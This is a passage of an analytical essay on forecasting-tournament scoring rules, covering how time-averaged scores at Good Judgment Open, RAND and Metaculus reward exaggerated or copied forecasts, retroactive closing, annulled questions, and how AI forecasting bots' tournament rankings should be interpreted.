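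A steep early fall would fit the 365-day table, but it could have other causes. When the question opened in October 2020, protesters were demanding Prayut's resignation in mass demonstrations. Forecasters could honestly have thought he was in immediate danger of losing office, then lowered their estimates as he stayed. The height of the curve doesn't show whether they reported honestly either. If he was equally likely to leave on any day, the best first-day report for someone who believed 25% was 66%, the same as the honest report of someone who believed 66%.

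A single question isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and a reader might have chosen this one for its shape. A better test would collect many by-date questions and check whether events the crowd gave a 30% chance in the first week happened about 30% of the time. It would then make the same comparison for questions with a fixed resolution date, or for similar questions on a platform that averages scores over a scheduled period. If the scoring rule were responsible, the early overestimates would appear mainly on by-date questions whose scores are averaged over the days they stayed open.

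Sempere and Lawsen don't think the forecasters on the Thai question were deliberately misreporting. They suggest that people who happen to give high early probabilities could rise on the leaderboard, or that forecasters could treat their scores as feedback and learn the habit without knowing why it works. The formula is easy to overlook. Schuler and colleagues ran tournaments on two Cultivate Labs platforms in 2019, and discovered how the score treated early mistakes only when they tried to calculate it from their own data.

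There is one example of a forecaster openly considering how timing affects points. A Foretell question asked whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A forecaster in the site's top 1% commented that a Yes would earn a lot of points, while a No could come only years later, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". This is also an outcome-dependent weight, but it comes from the forecaster's impatience, so it would remain even if the platform switched to a scheduled-period average.

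### Extremizing and the IARPA tournament

The flaw may also have affected research on how to combine forecasts. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament between research teams from 2011 to 2015, and the Good Judgment Project won it. The project's method included extremizing, which means moving the crowd's combined probability away from 50%, according to *Superforecasting* (2015) by Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project. For example, a forecast of 70% might become 85%. The usual justification is that forecasters each hold different evidence, so their average forecast is less confident than that of a person with all the evidence would be.

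Sempere and Lawsen prove that an open-period average can reward extremizing even when the original probability was correct. In the earlier example, where the question closes at the halfway point if Yes happens, extremizing an honest 60% to 75% improves the expected score by about 11%, from 0.168 to 0.150. Under a proper score, the same change would make the expected score about 9% worse.

But the incentive is to overstate the chance of a Yes, which extremizing does only when the probability is above 50%. The earlier four-day example, with a 25% chance each day, shows the difference when an aggregator extremizes the honest probabilities in both directions. The last column gives each day's contribution to the change in the expected score, where negative numbers are improvements.

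| Day | Honest probability | Extremized report | Change in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 75% | −0.008 |
| 2 | 58% | 65% | −0.002 |
| 3 | 44% | 35% | +0.002 |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | +0.0003 |

The whole improvement comes from the first two days, when extremizing raises the probability. On the last two days it lowers the probability and makes the score worse. Overall, the expected score improves from 0.193 to 0.185. (Sempere and Lawsen print 0.182, which matches a first-day report of 80% instead of the 75% they list.)

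This makes the implications for the IARPA tournament hard to predict. On a by-date question with a probability below 50%, extremizing lowers the forecast, and the open-period average penalizes that. If the tournament had many such questions, the flaw could have made extremizing look less useful than it was.

Sempere and Lawsen think the effect on the research was probably small, though they call this a subjective estimate. According to Good Judgment, its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team in the tournament, so an undeserved advantage of 10% to 20% would not have changed the winner. The company also attributes its success to how it selected forecasters, trained them, put them in teams and aggregated their forecasts. But researchers who search through data for the algorithm with the best score are likely to pick one that benefits from flaws in the score, whether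 or not they understand those flaws.

The 10% to 20% figure offers little reassurance because it comes from constructed examples, not tournament data. In the example of the 10% event, a false report cuts the expected score by more than two thirds. The better argument is that rival teams presumably had the same opportunity to benefit from the flaw. That makes the flaw less likely to have decided the tournament, but it doesn't establish how much extremizing helps under a proper score.

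Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, reports that simple extremizing later improved the crowd's Brier score there, even when forecasters could already see the crowd's forecast. But if the company averaged that score over the days each question was open, as it does for individual forecasters, the comparison has the same flaw.

### Replies from Good Judgment and Cultivate Labs

When Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, the company said it already knew about the problem from an unpublished paper by Karvetski, Minto and Twardy, *Proper scoring of contingent stopping questions*. It said it had raised the issue with IARPA during the tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting the score. It also said that its superforecasters' private platform uses a proper scoring rule.

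Sempere and Lawsen don't report the reasons for the vote. The participants may have thought the problem was minor, wanted to avoid changing the rules midway, or had some other motive. The private platform's proper scoring rule doesn't fully protect the company's forecasts, because Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top scorers on Good Judgment Open. Someone who habitually gives high early probabilities could be recruited partly because of the flaw in the public site's scoring, then keep the habit on the private platform.

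Roesch's comments are the closest thing to a reply from Cultivate Labs, but they respond to Sempere's earlier post, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, from November 2020. That post covers prizes, withholding information, choosing easy questions and copying the crowd. It doesn't mention time weighting, so the comments don't answer the later proof.

Roesch argues that relative scores encourage people to forecast where they can improve on the crowd, and reward those who are right early because they collect points over more days. Roesch also says that getting people to forecast at all is a much bigger problem than imperfect incentives for choosing questions. A similar argument could support the open-period average, because a scheduled-period average gives little weight to a question that ends early, which may disappoint the people who forecast it correctly. But participation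 is valuable to the platform's clients mainly because it produces good probabilities, and the open-period average rewards bad probabilities on by-date questions.

Cultivate Labs had also discussed replacing the Brier score with the spherical score, another proper scoring rule, because users often complained that the Brier score punishes misses more than it rewards hits. The switch would not have fixed the problem, because the odds formula holds for every proper score. The best report for the 10% event would still have been 74%.

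### The rules in 2026

Nobody can exploit the rule on RAND's platform any longer, because RAND has ended its Forecasting Initiative and shut the platform down. A read-only archive remains, which ranks 3,433 forecasters by relative Brier score.

RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the rules that applied before the closure. Only a forecaster's last forecast of each day counted, and the leaderboards generally used an "Accuracy Score (or Relative Brier Score)". RAND's summary doesn't specify the denominator, but RAND probably used the Cultivate Labs formula that Schuler and colleagues describe, since it is also called Accuracy Score. That formula divides by the number of days the question was open.

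RAND also allowed forecasters to quit a question, after which they received no daily scores. Under Schuler and colleagues' formula, this would have made the flaw easier to exploit. A forecaster could report 74% for the first two weeks of a one-year question and then quit. If the question ended early with a Yes, the whole score would come from the 74% forecast. If it stayed open, the penalty for those two weeks would be averaged over the full year, and the forecaster wouldn't need to keep updating.

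Which rule Good Judgment Open uses in 2026 is less certain. Schuler and colleagues described an average over the open period in 2020, as did Sempere and Lawsen in 2021, but the site may have changed its rule since then. This could be checked on a question that ended early. If someone whose forecast stood from the first day to the last receives full weight for it, the site still divides by the number of days the question was open.

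## Early resolution and retroactive closing at Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the flaw in the Cultivate Labs score by dividing the total score by the time a question was scheduled to stay open. If the question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is zero. Honest reports then have the best expected score, but forecasters who were right about an early event get surprisingly few points for it. Forecasters often prefer retroactive closing, in which Metaculus later sets the closing time to before the deciding event and averages scores only up to then. On by-date questions, this again lets forecasters raise their expected score by making false reports.

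### Zeros after an early ending

Metaculus explains the rule with the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, forecasters could exploit it by predicting close to 100% at first and less later.

"Close to 100%" is an exaggeration except in the first moments after the question opens. Suppose the question runs for five years and a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of a landing, spread evenly over that time. With an open-period average, the odds formula gives a best report of 73% an hour after opening, 51% after a month and 29% after a year without a landing, while the honest probabilities are 20%, 20% and 17%.

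Metaculus removes this incentive by treating each day, or even each second, as a separate question with its own weight in the average. The weights don't have to be equal, as long as Metaculus sets them in advance.

Metaculus could fill the remaining days with any fixed number instead of zero without changing the best report, because the forecaster's probability has no effect on that number. A forecast of 50% earns zero on the baseline score, and an average forecaster earns zero on the peer score, which compares forecasters with each other.

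An older copy of the same FAQ, from April 2024, gives an example. Alex has a performance review this week and sees a 20% chance of failing it and losing their job immediately. If Alex passes, there is still a 5% chance of losing the job at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. Metaculus compares this with a forecaster who reports 99% in the first week and 5% afterwards. The table also includes 93%, which the odds formula gives as the best first-week report under an open-period average.

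| First-week report | Score if Alex loses the job this week, open-period average | The same, scheduled-period average | Expected score, open-period average | Expected score, scheduled-period average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | −106 | −2 | +36 | +56 |
| 93% | +90 | +2 | +70 | +52 |
| 99% | +99 | +2 | +68 | +48 |

With an open-period average, the report of 99% scores nearly twice as much as the honest one. With a scheduled-period average, the honest report scores higher, because a correct call in the first week earns only 2 points, too few to offset the points lost by exaggerating in the years when Alex keeps the job.

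Metaculus calls the zeros "score truncation". The name is easy to misread because an open-period average also shortens the period it divides by when a question ends early. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the Cultivate Labs score, and Metaculus's truncation fixes it. A platform that says it "truncates" early resolutions could therefore mean either that the scores stop or that the denominator shrinks.

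### Small scores for correct forecasts

The rule's drawback is clearest on a question that ends soon after it opens. Suppose someone forecasts 90% on the first day of a 365-day question, leaves the forecast in place, and the event happens on day 30. Their baseline score is +7. If the event had happened on the last day, the same forecast would have scored +85. The Metaculus FAQ addresses these low scores under the heading "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

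Penalties for mistakes shrink by the same factor. A forecaster who said 10% on that question loses 19 points instead of 232, so the two forecasters are 26 points apart, compared with 317 if the event had come on the last day. Good and bad forecasters therefore get similar scores on a question that ends early. This loses information about who forecasts fast-moving events well, where good early forecasts may have been especially useful.

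Metaculus could soften the disappointment by giving every participant the same number of points for the unused days. Since the bonus wouldn't depend on anyone's probability, forecasters would still do best by reporting honestly. But people who had been wrong would also receive it, and it would attract forecasters to questions that seemed likely to end early, even if they had nothing useful to add.

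A better answer to the complaint is that the forecaster earned points at the usual rate. Thirty days of good forecasts earn as many points on this question as on one that runs for the whole year. The forecaster has lost the chance to keep collecting points for an answer that everybody now knows.

### How the rule developed

Metaculus began averaging scores over time in October 2016. Its announcement, *New scoring system*, said that the change rewarded people for being right early and for as long as possible. It added that the new system "fixes a concern with how early resolutions are treated", but did not explain the concern.

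The zeros were probably part of that change. Until late 2023, Metaculus used as its main score a points system that divided by the time from the opening to the scheduled close and counted the time after an early resolution as zero. A draft policy from about 2019 or early 2020 also describes the cut in points as necessary to prevent "gaming".

In its 2016 announcement, Metaculus acknowledged the disadvantage that a last-minute forecast now had very little effect on the score. It was considering basing part of the score on the final forecast, and later did so by adding a bonus for the forecast standing when the question closed. The bonus was worth half as much as all the points from the time average, and Metaculus awarded it only when a question reached its close before resolving.

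The bonus gave forecasters who updated at the close no reason to misreport. It looks like an outcome-dependent weight, because on a by-date question every No received it, while a Yes before the close did not. But it applied to a single moment, when forecasters already knew that the question was still open, so it had the same effect on their incentives as counting one day double.

The bonus made the small scores smaller. A forecaster with a constant score on a question that ended halfway through received a third of the available points instead of half. After feedback from users, Metaculus dropped the bonus in May 2022 and instead multiplied the points from the time average by 1.5.

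Metaculus also changed its advice about when questions should close. It used to recommend closing a question about whether an event would happen by a deadline between half and two thirds of the way to that deadline. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* now recommend closing shortly before the question is due to resolve, and attribute the old advice to the scoring system of the time. The bonus is a likely reason, because No is almost certain if such a question is still open just before its deadline, and the bonus would have rewarded a very easy forecast. Closing early doesn't distort reports if everyone knows the closing date in advance, but it leaves the platform without new forecasts for a third or more of the period.

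### When Metaculus closes questions retroactively

For some questions, nobody knows in advance when the deciding event will happen. Weather may delay a rocket launch by weeks, so whoever writes a question about whether the launch will succeed has to schedule a late closing date. If the launch then goes ahead on time, everyone receives a small score. Retroactive closing avoids this by treating the question as if it had been due to close just before the launch.

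The draft policy's date is approximate, inferred from its place in the site's numbering of questions. The draft allowed retroactive closing if the chance of a Yes did not depend on when the event happened. Metaculus wrote that this "accords full points to the question", meaning that the average covers only the shortened period. The draft ruled out retroactive closing for events that could happen at any time with a roughly steady frequency, because the chance of a Yes then declines as the deadline approaches.

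The distinction is right because if a launch has the same chance of success in March as in September, the question's length is no evidence about the answer. A short question gives each forecast more weight, but equally for successes and failures, so forecasters still do best by reporting their honest probabilities.

Real launches fit this description only approximately, since engineers sometimes delay a launch because they have found a fault. Suppose a rocket is equally likely to launch after one month, with a 95% chance of success, or after four months, with an 85% chance. The honest forecast at the start is 90%. But the first month's forecast makes up the whole average score if the launch is on time and only a quarter of it after a delay, and on-time launches succeed more often. The report with the best expected score is therefore 93%, which lowers the reported risk of failure by almost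 a third, from 10% to 7%.

The rule in the general FAQ, as of November 2026, is stricter than the draft. Metaculus prohibits retroactive closing unless the timing of the event is unknown and the outcome is independent of that timing. Launches still qualify, but early elections do not, because a government tends to call one early when it expects to win.

Suppose a government is equally likely to hold an election in three months, with an 80% chance of winning, or on the scheduled date in twelve months, with a 40% chance. The honest forecast is 60%. If Metaculus closed the question just before the election and awarded full points, forecasters would maximize their expected score by reporting 72% during the first three months.

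Metaculus has also reversed its position on questions about a count reaching a threshold. The draft allowed such a question to specify an end some time before the count crossed the threshold, because the answer becomes more obvious as the count approaches it. The FAQ now lists a question of this kind as a mistake. It asked when the number of working satellites in orbit would exceed 5,000, and was to close retroactively on the day of the launch that took the number past 5,000, so the closing date depended directly on the answer.

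Metaculus has also changed how it treats badly written questions. Under the draft, moderators were to follow the closing terms in a question's text unless circumstances were exceptional. Metaculus now ignores those terms if they are inappropriate. This protects the score, but a forecaster who believes the text and doesn't know about the policy still has a reason to report a false probability.

### Forecasts that count only if nothing happens

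Retroactive closing on a by-date question can distort reported probabilities in two ways, by discarding forecasts made shortly before the event and by averaging the rest over a shorter period. These effects work in opposite directions, so we first consider a platform that discards forecasts but still weights the rest by their share of the scheduled period.

Suppose a question has 14 days left, and the forecaster believes the event has a 20% chance of happening, with every day equally likely. If it happens, the platform retroactively closes the question seven days before the event, perhaps to stop people from earning points for following last-minute news. If it doesn't happen, all 14 days count toward the score.

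Today's forecast counts if the answer is No. If the answer is Yes, it counts only if the event is at least seven days away, which is true in half of the cases. The ratio of the weights is therefore ½, and the best report is

(0.2 × ½) / (0.2 × ½ + 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 11%

If a week passes without the event, the honest probability falls to 11%, because half of the possible dates are gone. But if the event happens in the remaining seven days, the platform will discard every forecast from this point on. These forecasts count only if the answer is No, so a forecaster scores best by reporting 0%.

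The same reasoning applies throughout the question. A forecast counts only if the next seven days pass without the event, so the best forecast to report today is the probability the forecaster would believe a week from now if the event had not happened by then.

A heavier penalty for confident mistakes would not help. The log score gives an infinite penalty for forecasting 0% before a Yes, but the platform would never apply it because a Yes erases the forecast. In the final week, when people might most need a warning, forecasters would maximize their expected scores by forecasting 0% for an event with an 11% chance of happening.

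### What full points would do

Forecasters like retroactive closing because it avoids small scores. To avoid them, the platform must divide the score by the length of the shortened period, which brings back the incentive to report too high a probability early in the question.

If the event in the same 14-day question happens on day 8, the platform retroactively closes the question at the end of day 1, and the first day's forecast makes up the entire score. If the event never happens, that forecast makes up one fourteenth of the score. The table compares the best reports with and without full points.

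| Day, if nothing has happened | Honest probability | Best report, scheduled-period weights | Best report, full points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 39% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 28% |
| 3 | 18% | 8% | 21% |
| 4 | 16% | 7% | 16% |
| 6 | 14% | 3% | 7% |
| 8 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

With full points, the best report starts at almost twice the honest probability, happens to match it on day 4, and then falls to zero. The two distortions together make the risk appear to fall from 39% to zero within a week, while the forecaster's real belief falls only from 20% to 11%.

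On longer questions, the early exaggeration is much larger than the effect of discarding a few days. With a 20% chance spread over 365 days and the same seven-day rule, the best first-day report with full points is 62%, the same as under the open-period average at Good Judgment Open. With scheduled-period weights, the best first-day report is still almost 20%, and the seven-day rule causes serious problems only towards the end.

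A platform could avoid both problems by closing the question when the event happens and keeping the scheduled-period weights. But this is score truncation, and it produces the small scores that retroactive closing was meant to prevent. On a by-date question, no closing time can both give full points for an early Yes and keep honest reports optimal.

### Events that come to light late

An event may settle a question days or weeks before a moderator resolves it, and in the meantime people can enter forecasts of nearly 100%. Metaculus therefore also lets moderators move the closing time back to a point when the answer was still uncertain, and forecasters keep only the points they had accumulated by then.

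Retroactive closing works well if the moderator sets the closing time to when the news became public, but less well if the moderator uses the time of the event and the public learned of it only later. Forecasts made in between were honest attempts to predict an outcome that wasn't yet publicly known, and the platform would discard them only if the answer was Yes.

Suppose the question is whether hackers will break into a company's network this year, and such break-ins are always discovered 60 days later. The forecaster believes the chance is 20%, spread evenly over the year. If no break-in has been discovered by the middle of the year, there is a 14% chance that one has already happened or will happen by the end of the year. But if the question closes retroactively on the day of the break-in, a forecast made at mid-year will count only if no break-in has happened yet, so the best report is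 11%. On the last day of the year, the honest probability is 4% but the best report is 0%, because the forecast won't count if there has been an undiscovered break-in.

Closing the question when the break-in becomes public solves this problem, because every forecast made without knowing the answer then counts. This approach fits the wording of the Metaculus rule, which depends on when the resolution was uncertain. The platform would also have to wait 60 days after the deadline before resolving the question as No.

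Rumours make the moderator's decision harder. News of a resignation, for example, may leak over several days before anyone confirms it. A cautious moderator might retroactively close the question as of a time before the first leak, so that nobody gains an advantage from inside information. But then a forecaster who responds to a rumour is scored on that response only if the rumour turns out to be false. The forecaster's best policy is to ignore even reliable rumours, which makes the forecasts less useful to everyone else.

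### Annulled questions

Metaculus can also cancel a question. It resolves a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled if the facts are clear but the question rests on a false assumption or an incomplete definition. Before April 2023, it used "Ambiguous" for both. In either case it gives no scores, so every forecast on the question has a weight of zero.

Annulling a question can be harmless even when the annulment depends on what happens in the world. Metaculus does this with pairs of conditional questions, such as "If it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" and the matching question for a dry day. If it stays dry today, Metaculus annuls the first question. A forecast on that question therefore counts only if it rains today, so the best report is the probability of rain tomorrow given rain today, which is the probability Metaculus wants.

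The problem arises when a question is more likely to be cancelled under one answer than under the other. One Metaculus question was whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A well-documented loss could have resolved it as Yes, but resolving it as No would have required extensive research to show that no such loss had happened anywhere. The realistic outcomes were therefore Yes and cancellation.

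If Metaculus had scored this question after a Yes and cancelled it otherwise, the best report would have been 100%, however unlikely the loss was. A less extreme imbalance also raises the best report. The next table gives the best report for a forecaster who believes an event is 10% likely and expects Metaculus to score every Yes but cancel some of the cases that should have been No.

| Share of No cases cancelled | Best report |
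|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% |

Occasional cancellations therefore do little harm, and a platform needs to worry mainly about questions that cannot in practice resolve to one of the answers. Metaculus's policy is to annul such a question even if a clear Yes occurs. It points out that otherwise experienced forecasters would notice the pattern and raise their probabilities on similar questions.

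Metaculus applied the same reasoning to a question about whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before December 31, 2022. Some troops, probably more than 100, had entered in February, but there was no clear evidence of the number. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous rather than keep it open in case a larger force entered later in the year. The uncertainty about February meant that it could never have resolved the question as No, so forecasters would have had a reason to report a confident Yes if it had stayed open.

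The policy requires administrators to cancel a question after a striking event that many forecasters correctly predicted, when cancelling will be least popular. It also depends on forecasters believing that administrators will cancel it. If a forecaster thinks there is even a one in ten chance that Metaculus will give in and score a clear Yes, while a No is certain to be cancelled, the best report is still 100%. The expected gain is smaller, but overstating the probability carries no penalty because only a Yes can be scored. Writing questions that can resolve either way is a more reliable protection, because administrators then have nothing to decide after the answer is known.

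## Entering early, updating often and copying the crowd in Metaculus tournaments

Because Metaculus divides scores by the scheduled period, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. But time-averaged scoring also rewards them for entering early, answering many questions, updating often and using other people's forecasts. Some of this improves the forecasts that Metaculus publishes, and some only moves points between participants. AI systems can do all of it with less effort than people, which makes the systems' tournament results harder to interpret.

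### From peer scores to prizes

The peer score is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 40% and 60%, and the answer is Yes. Their peer scores are −90, +14 and +75. Before rounding, the peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Metaculus averages peer scores over the scheduled period, with zeros for the time before a forecaster enters. If the person at 60% had joined halfway through, they would have averaged about +38.

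Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their peer scores. Since March 2024 it has divided the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. In its bot tournament for the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus paid $4,477 to the winner, which had 3,833 points, and $918 to the bot in eleventh place, which had 1,735. The winner received 4.9 times as much money for 2.2 times as many points.

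Squaring a forecaster's total score gives them a stronger reason to answer every question and start early, but it also slightly distorts their reports. An extra point is worth more when the total is larger, and the total is larger if the question resolves in the forecaster's favor, so that outcome gets extra weight. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 60% likely and everyone else reports 40%. If the forecaster expects 1,000 points from other questions, the odds formula gives a best report of 62%. With only 300 points, it gives 70%. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, and these numbers support that. Awarding a prize only for first place distorts reports much more. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) addresses that problem.

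### Answering everything from the first day

A better-than-average forecaster who enters every question halfway through earns about half the points they would have earned from the start, and about a quarter of the prize, because prizes scale with the square of the points.

Early forecasts can be very useful because readers of a new question have few others to go on. Ranking by the sum also removes a reason to avoid difficult questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster trying to keep a low average Brier score should skip some questions even if they know the exact probability. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%.

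Averages also favour luck. When Metaculus tried ranking users by average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. It now adds imaginary questions with a score of zero for anyone with fewer than 40 answers. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus says this is deliberate, because more answers make it easier to tell skill from luck.

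The drawback is that a high rank partly reflects persistence. Entropic Thoughts' *Retrospective* is one participant's account of a Metaculus Quarterly Cup, the predecessor of today's Metaculus Cup. The participant finished in the top 50 of more than 800 entrants, but only 35th among the 78 who had answered at least a quarter of the questions.

That tournament used an older rule, which multiplied coverage by *e* to the power of the total score. The score compared each forecast with the crowd's median, and the author's total was about −1.9. A forecaster with that total who answered every question would still rank above one who matched the crowd exactly on a tenth of the tournament. Under the current rule, a negative total earns no prize, so only forecasters who are better than average, or can copy someone who is, can win money by taking part.

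### Why copying beats staying out

Copying the crowd's average forecast never gives a negative peer score, whatever the answer turns out to be. The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

ln((*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*) ≥ (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If the answer is Yes, the left side is the copier's log score and the right side is the average score of the others. If the answer is No, the same inequality holds for the probabilities of No. The two sides are equal only if everyone gives the same probability. Sempere and Lawsen prove the equivalent result for the Brier score, which is convex and lower for better forecasts.

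In the earlier example, a fourth person who knows nothing about the question could submit the average of the three forecasts, 40%. They would score +10 if the answer is Yes and +4 if it is No. Since peer scores add up to zero, these points come from the other participants. If the answer is Yes, the score of the person who forecast 60% falls from +75 to +64.

Metaculus shows forecasters a median, which doesn't have the same guarantee. If the others report 10%, 10% and 90%, a forecaster who copies the median of 10% loses 73 points if the question resolves Yes. In practice the median does very well. The Community Prediction, Metaculus's median with extra weight on recent forecasts, has an average peer score of 14.8, according to Metaculus. It has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

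Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot that copied the median would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and taken about 15% of the prize money. If its owner had shared it with friends, ten such bots would almost certainly have taken most of the money. This was under the older rule, which gave a copier exactly zero points. Zero was enough to win because most people scored worse than the crowd, and the bot also earned full coverage.

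A forecast copied from the crowd adds no information and can make the crowd's forecast slower to change. Suppose ten people follow a question closely, and twenty others have copied the crowd's forecast of 30%. If news leads the ten to move to 70%, the median of all thirty stays at 30%. The twenty can't fix this by copying more often, because the median they are copying hasn't moved. Giving recent forecasts more weight helps if the copiers have stopped updating, but not if they are bots that enter the same number again every hour.

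Sempere and Lawsen are less concerned about people who start from the crowd's forecast and adjust it a little. The adjustments may improve the crowd's forecast, and beginners get a lot of practice this way. Sempere and Lawsen also doubt that many people would enjoy copying for long, though boredom is much less likely to stop software. One of them, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought copying could put a new user in the top 100 within months.

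Forecasters who expect others to use their work also have a reason to keep evidence to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen heard from one of Metaculus's top ten forecasters, who had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because "it's better for me not to share".

### Stale forecasts and constant updates

Many questions have forecasts that nobody has revised in weeks. Suppose the forecasts on whether something will happen by a certain date still stand at 40%, although the deadline is close and the probability should now be 10%. A newcomer who enters 10% can expect about 23 points for each day's worth of weight, and may only need to check the date to make that forecast.

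If the correction moves the published number, it helps anyone who reads the forecast. But it shows little about the newcomer's judgment, because the people who left the 40% forecast unchanged might have made the same correction if asked that day.

Forecasters can earn part of this reward without any news. Take the 365-day question with a 20% chance of a Yes, spread evenly over the year. One forecaster enters 20% and never returns, while another lowers the probability as time passes. They have the same beliefs at the start and the same information afterwards, yet the second can expect to score 4.3 points more. A forecaster who updated only once a month would still get all but about 0.1 points of that gain.

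Speed matters more when there is news. Suppose an announcement raises the honest probability from 30% to 80%. A forecaster who reacts a day before everyone else gains about 1.8 points on a question open for 30 days, and 7.6 points on one open for a week. The early update may be valuable to somebody making a decision that day, but it is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the slower forecasters may have been asleep or at work.

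Metaculus says it uses time averages because they encourage updates, "which serves our mission to provide accurate real-time forecasts to consumers". It also accepts that people can score poorly because they are short of time and forget to update, which makes good judgment harder to identify. Time averaging is therefore better suited to producing current forecasts than to ranking forecasters.

### Hiding the crowd or scoring one moment

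Metaculus's main defence against copying is the hidden period, a stretch at the start of a question when it doesn't show the Community Prediction. By default this has lasted two or three days, though in some tournaments it has lasted weeks. Metaculus can also count coverage during the hidden period more heavily, or count only that coverage.

Metaculus's 2022 essay works through a small tournament with three forecasters, a copying bot and $1,000 in prizes. The bot wins $68 if coverage on every day counts, but nothing if only coverage while the crowd's forecast is hidden counts, because it then has no forecast to copy. A smarter bot could enter 50% until the crowd's forecast appears and then copy it. Metaculus estimated from the data of two tournaments that hiding the crowd's median for 20% to 30% of each question's life would have put this smarter bot in the bottom half.

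The switch to peer scores weakened the defence against copying. The current prize formula has no separate factor for coverage, so a bot can stay out while the Community Prediction is hidden, score zero for that period, and copy it afterwards. If the crowd's advantage were the same throughout, copying from the fourth day of a 30-day question would earn about 13 of the Community Prediction's 14.8 points.

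Going back to the older relative score, which compares each forecast with the crowd's, would eliminate the gain from copying. But Metaculus replaced it because most forecasters had negative scores, which demoralized many of them and discouraged them from entering tournaments. A longer hidden period would also work, but the public would have to wait longer for a forecast.

Another option is to score forecasts at only one moment. Metaculus has proposed a leaderboard based on the last forecast before the hidden period ends, and its spot scores now usually work this way. Such a leaderboard would reward judgment without requiring updates, and nobody could gain by copying the crowd or finding stale questions. But if a platform used only this kind of scoring, its published forecasts would soon be out of date, because later updates wouldn't affect anyone's score.

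A second proposal would score the forecast each person has in place when 10% of a question's life has passed. This gives people more time to enter, but the crowd's forecast may be visible by then, and a bot could copy it just before the deadline. On a by-date question, nobody would get a score if the event happened in the first 10%, so someone who enters once and never returns would do best by reporting the probability that will be right if the question is still open at that point. In the 365-day example, this would lower their forecast slightly, from 20% to 18%.

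Metaculus has also suggested weighting peer scores by coverage on leaderboards that use an average. At present, if a forecaster averages +20 over 40 questions, then joins another halfway through and forecasts equally well from then on, their average falls to 19.8. With the weighting, it would stay at 20. The change would reduce the penalty for entering late but would not address copying.

Group rewards give people a reason to improve the crowd's forecast rather than just beat it. Metaculus (2026) has promised to add $2,500 to the $5,000 prize pool of its Fall 2026 Metaculus Cup if the Community Prediction beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. The incentive is weak for any one person, since a participant who expects 2% of the prize money would gain only $50.

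### What the bots' results measure

AI systems have risen quickly in tournaments designed for people, where a bot that keeps forecasting can overtake people who stop. In early 2025, professional forecasters gave a 0.7% chance that one of Metaculus's own bots would reach the top 100 of the Quarterly Cup, where the bots then ranked 277th and 299th. One of them did, and Metaculus concluded that the professionals had given too much weight to the bots' poor start.

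The next table compares the best AI result in three later Cups with that of a simple bot run by Metaculus. The bot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 2026.

| Cup | Best AI system | Metaculus's bot, all entrants | Metaculus's bot, among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
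| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026, Metaculus's bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those who answered most of the questions. The best systems are clearly much stronger. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system was leading the Summer 2026 Cup on August 20, while it was still under way, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. (De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.) The crowd was still hard to beat in summer 2025, when the Community Prediction would have finished five places above Mantic.

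Nobody appears to have published how much of these results comes from updating more often than people do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI systems as "faster and more diligent than humans", and a time average rewards both. Metaculus has the data to measure the effect. It could score everyone's forecasts as they stood when the Community Prediction appeared and compare that ranking with the official one. It could also rescore each bot with its forecasts held fixed for a day or a week at a time and see how many points it loses.

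Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments for bots come closer to measuring judgment alone. In spring 2026, each question was open to bots for only 90 minutes, and Metaculus scored the forecasts standing at the close. It hid the forecasts of the ten professionals, who had three days per question, so the bots had nobody to copy. The bots also couldn't gain by updating later or finding stale questions.

Under these rules, the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best bots fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026, and Wilson reports a lead of 0.26 for the summer. Individual professionals kept a clearer advantage, taking the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer. Lowering a forecast as time passed added 4.3 points in the 365-day example, and on a time-averaged score a gain of that size could easily decide a contest between forecasters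 as closely matched as these two teams.

Mantic's results in spring 2026 may show how much the format matters. Its bot averaged 12.9 points on the questions shared with the professionals, while the lowest-scoring professional averaged 18.6. Yet Mantic was in the top ten of that season's Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. Diligence could explain part of the difference, but most Cup entrants are amateurs, and Mantic may have used different versions of its system in the two contests.

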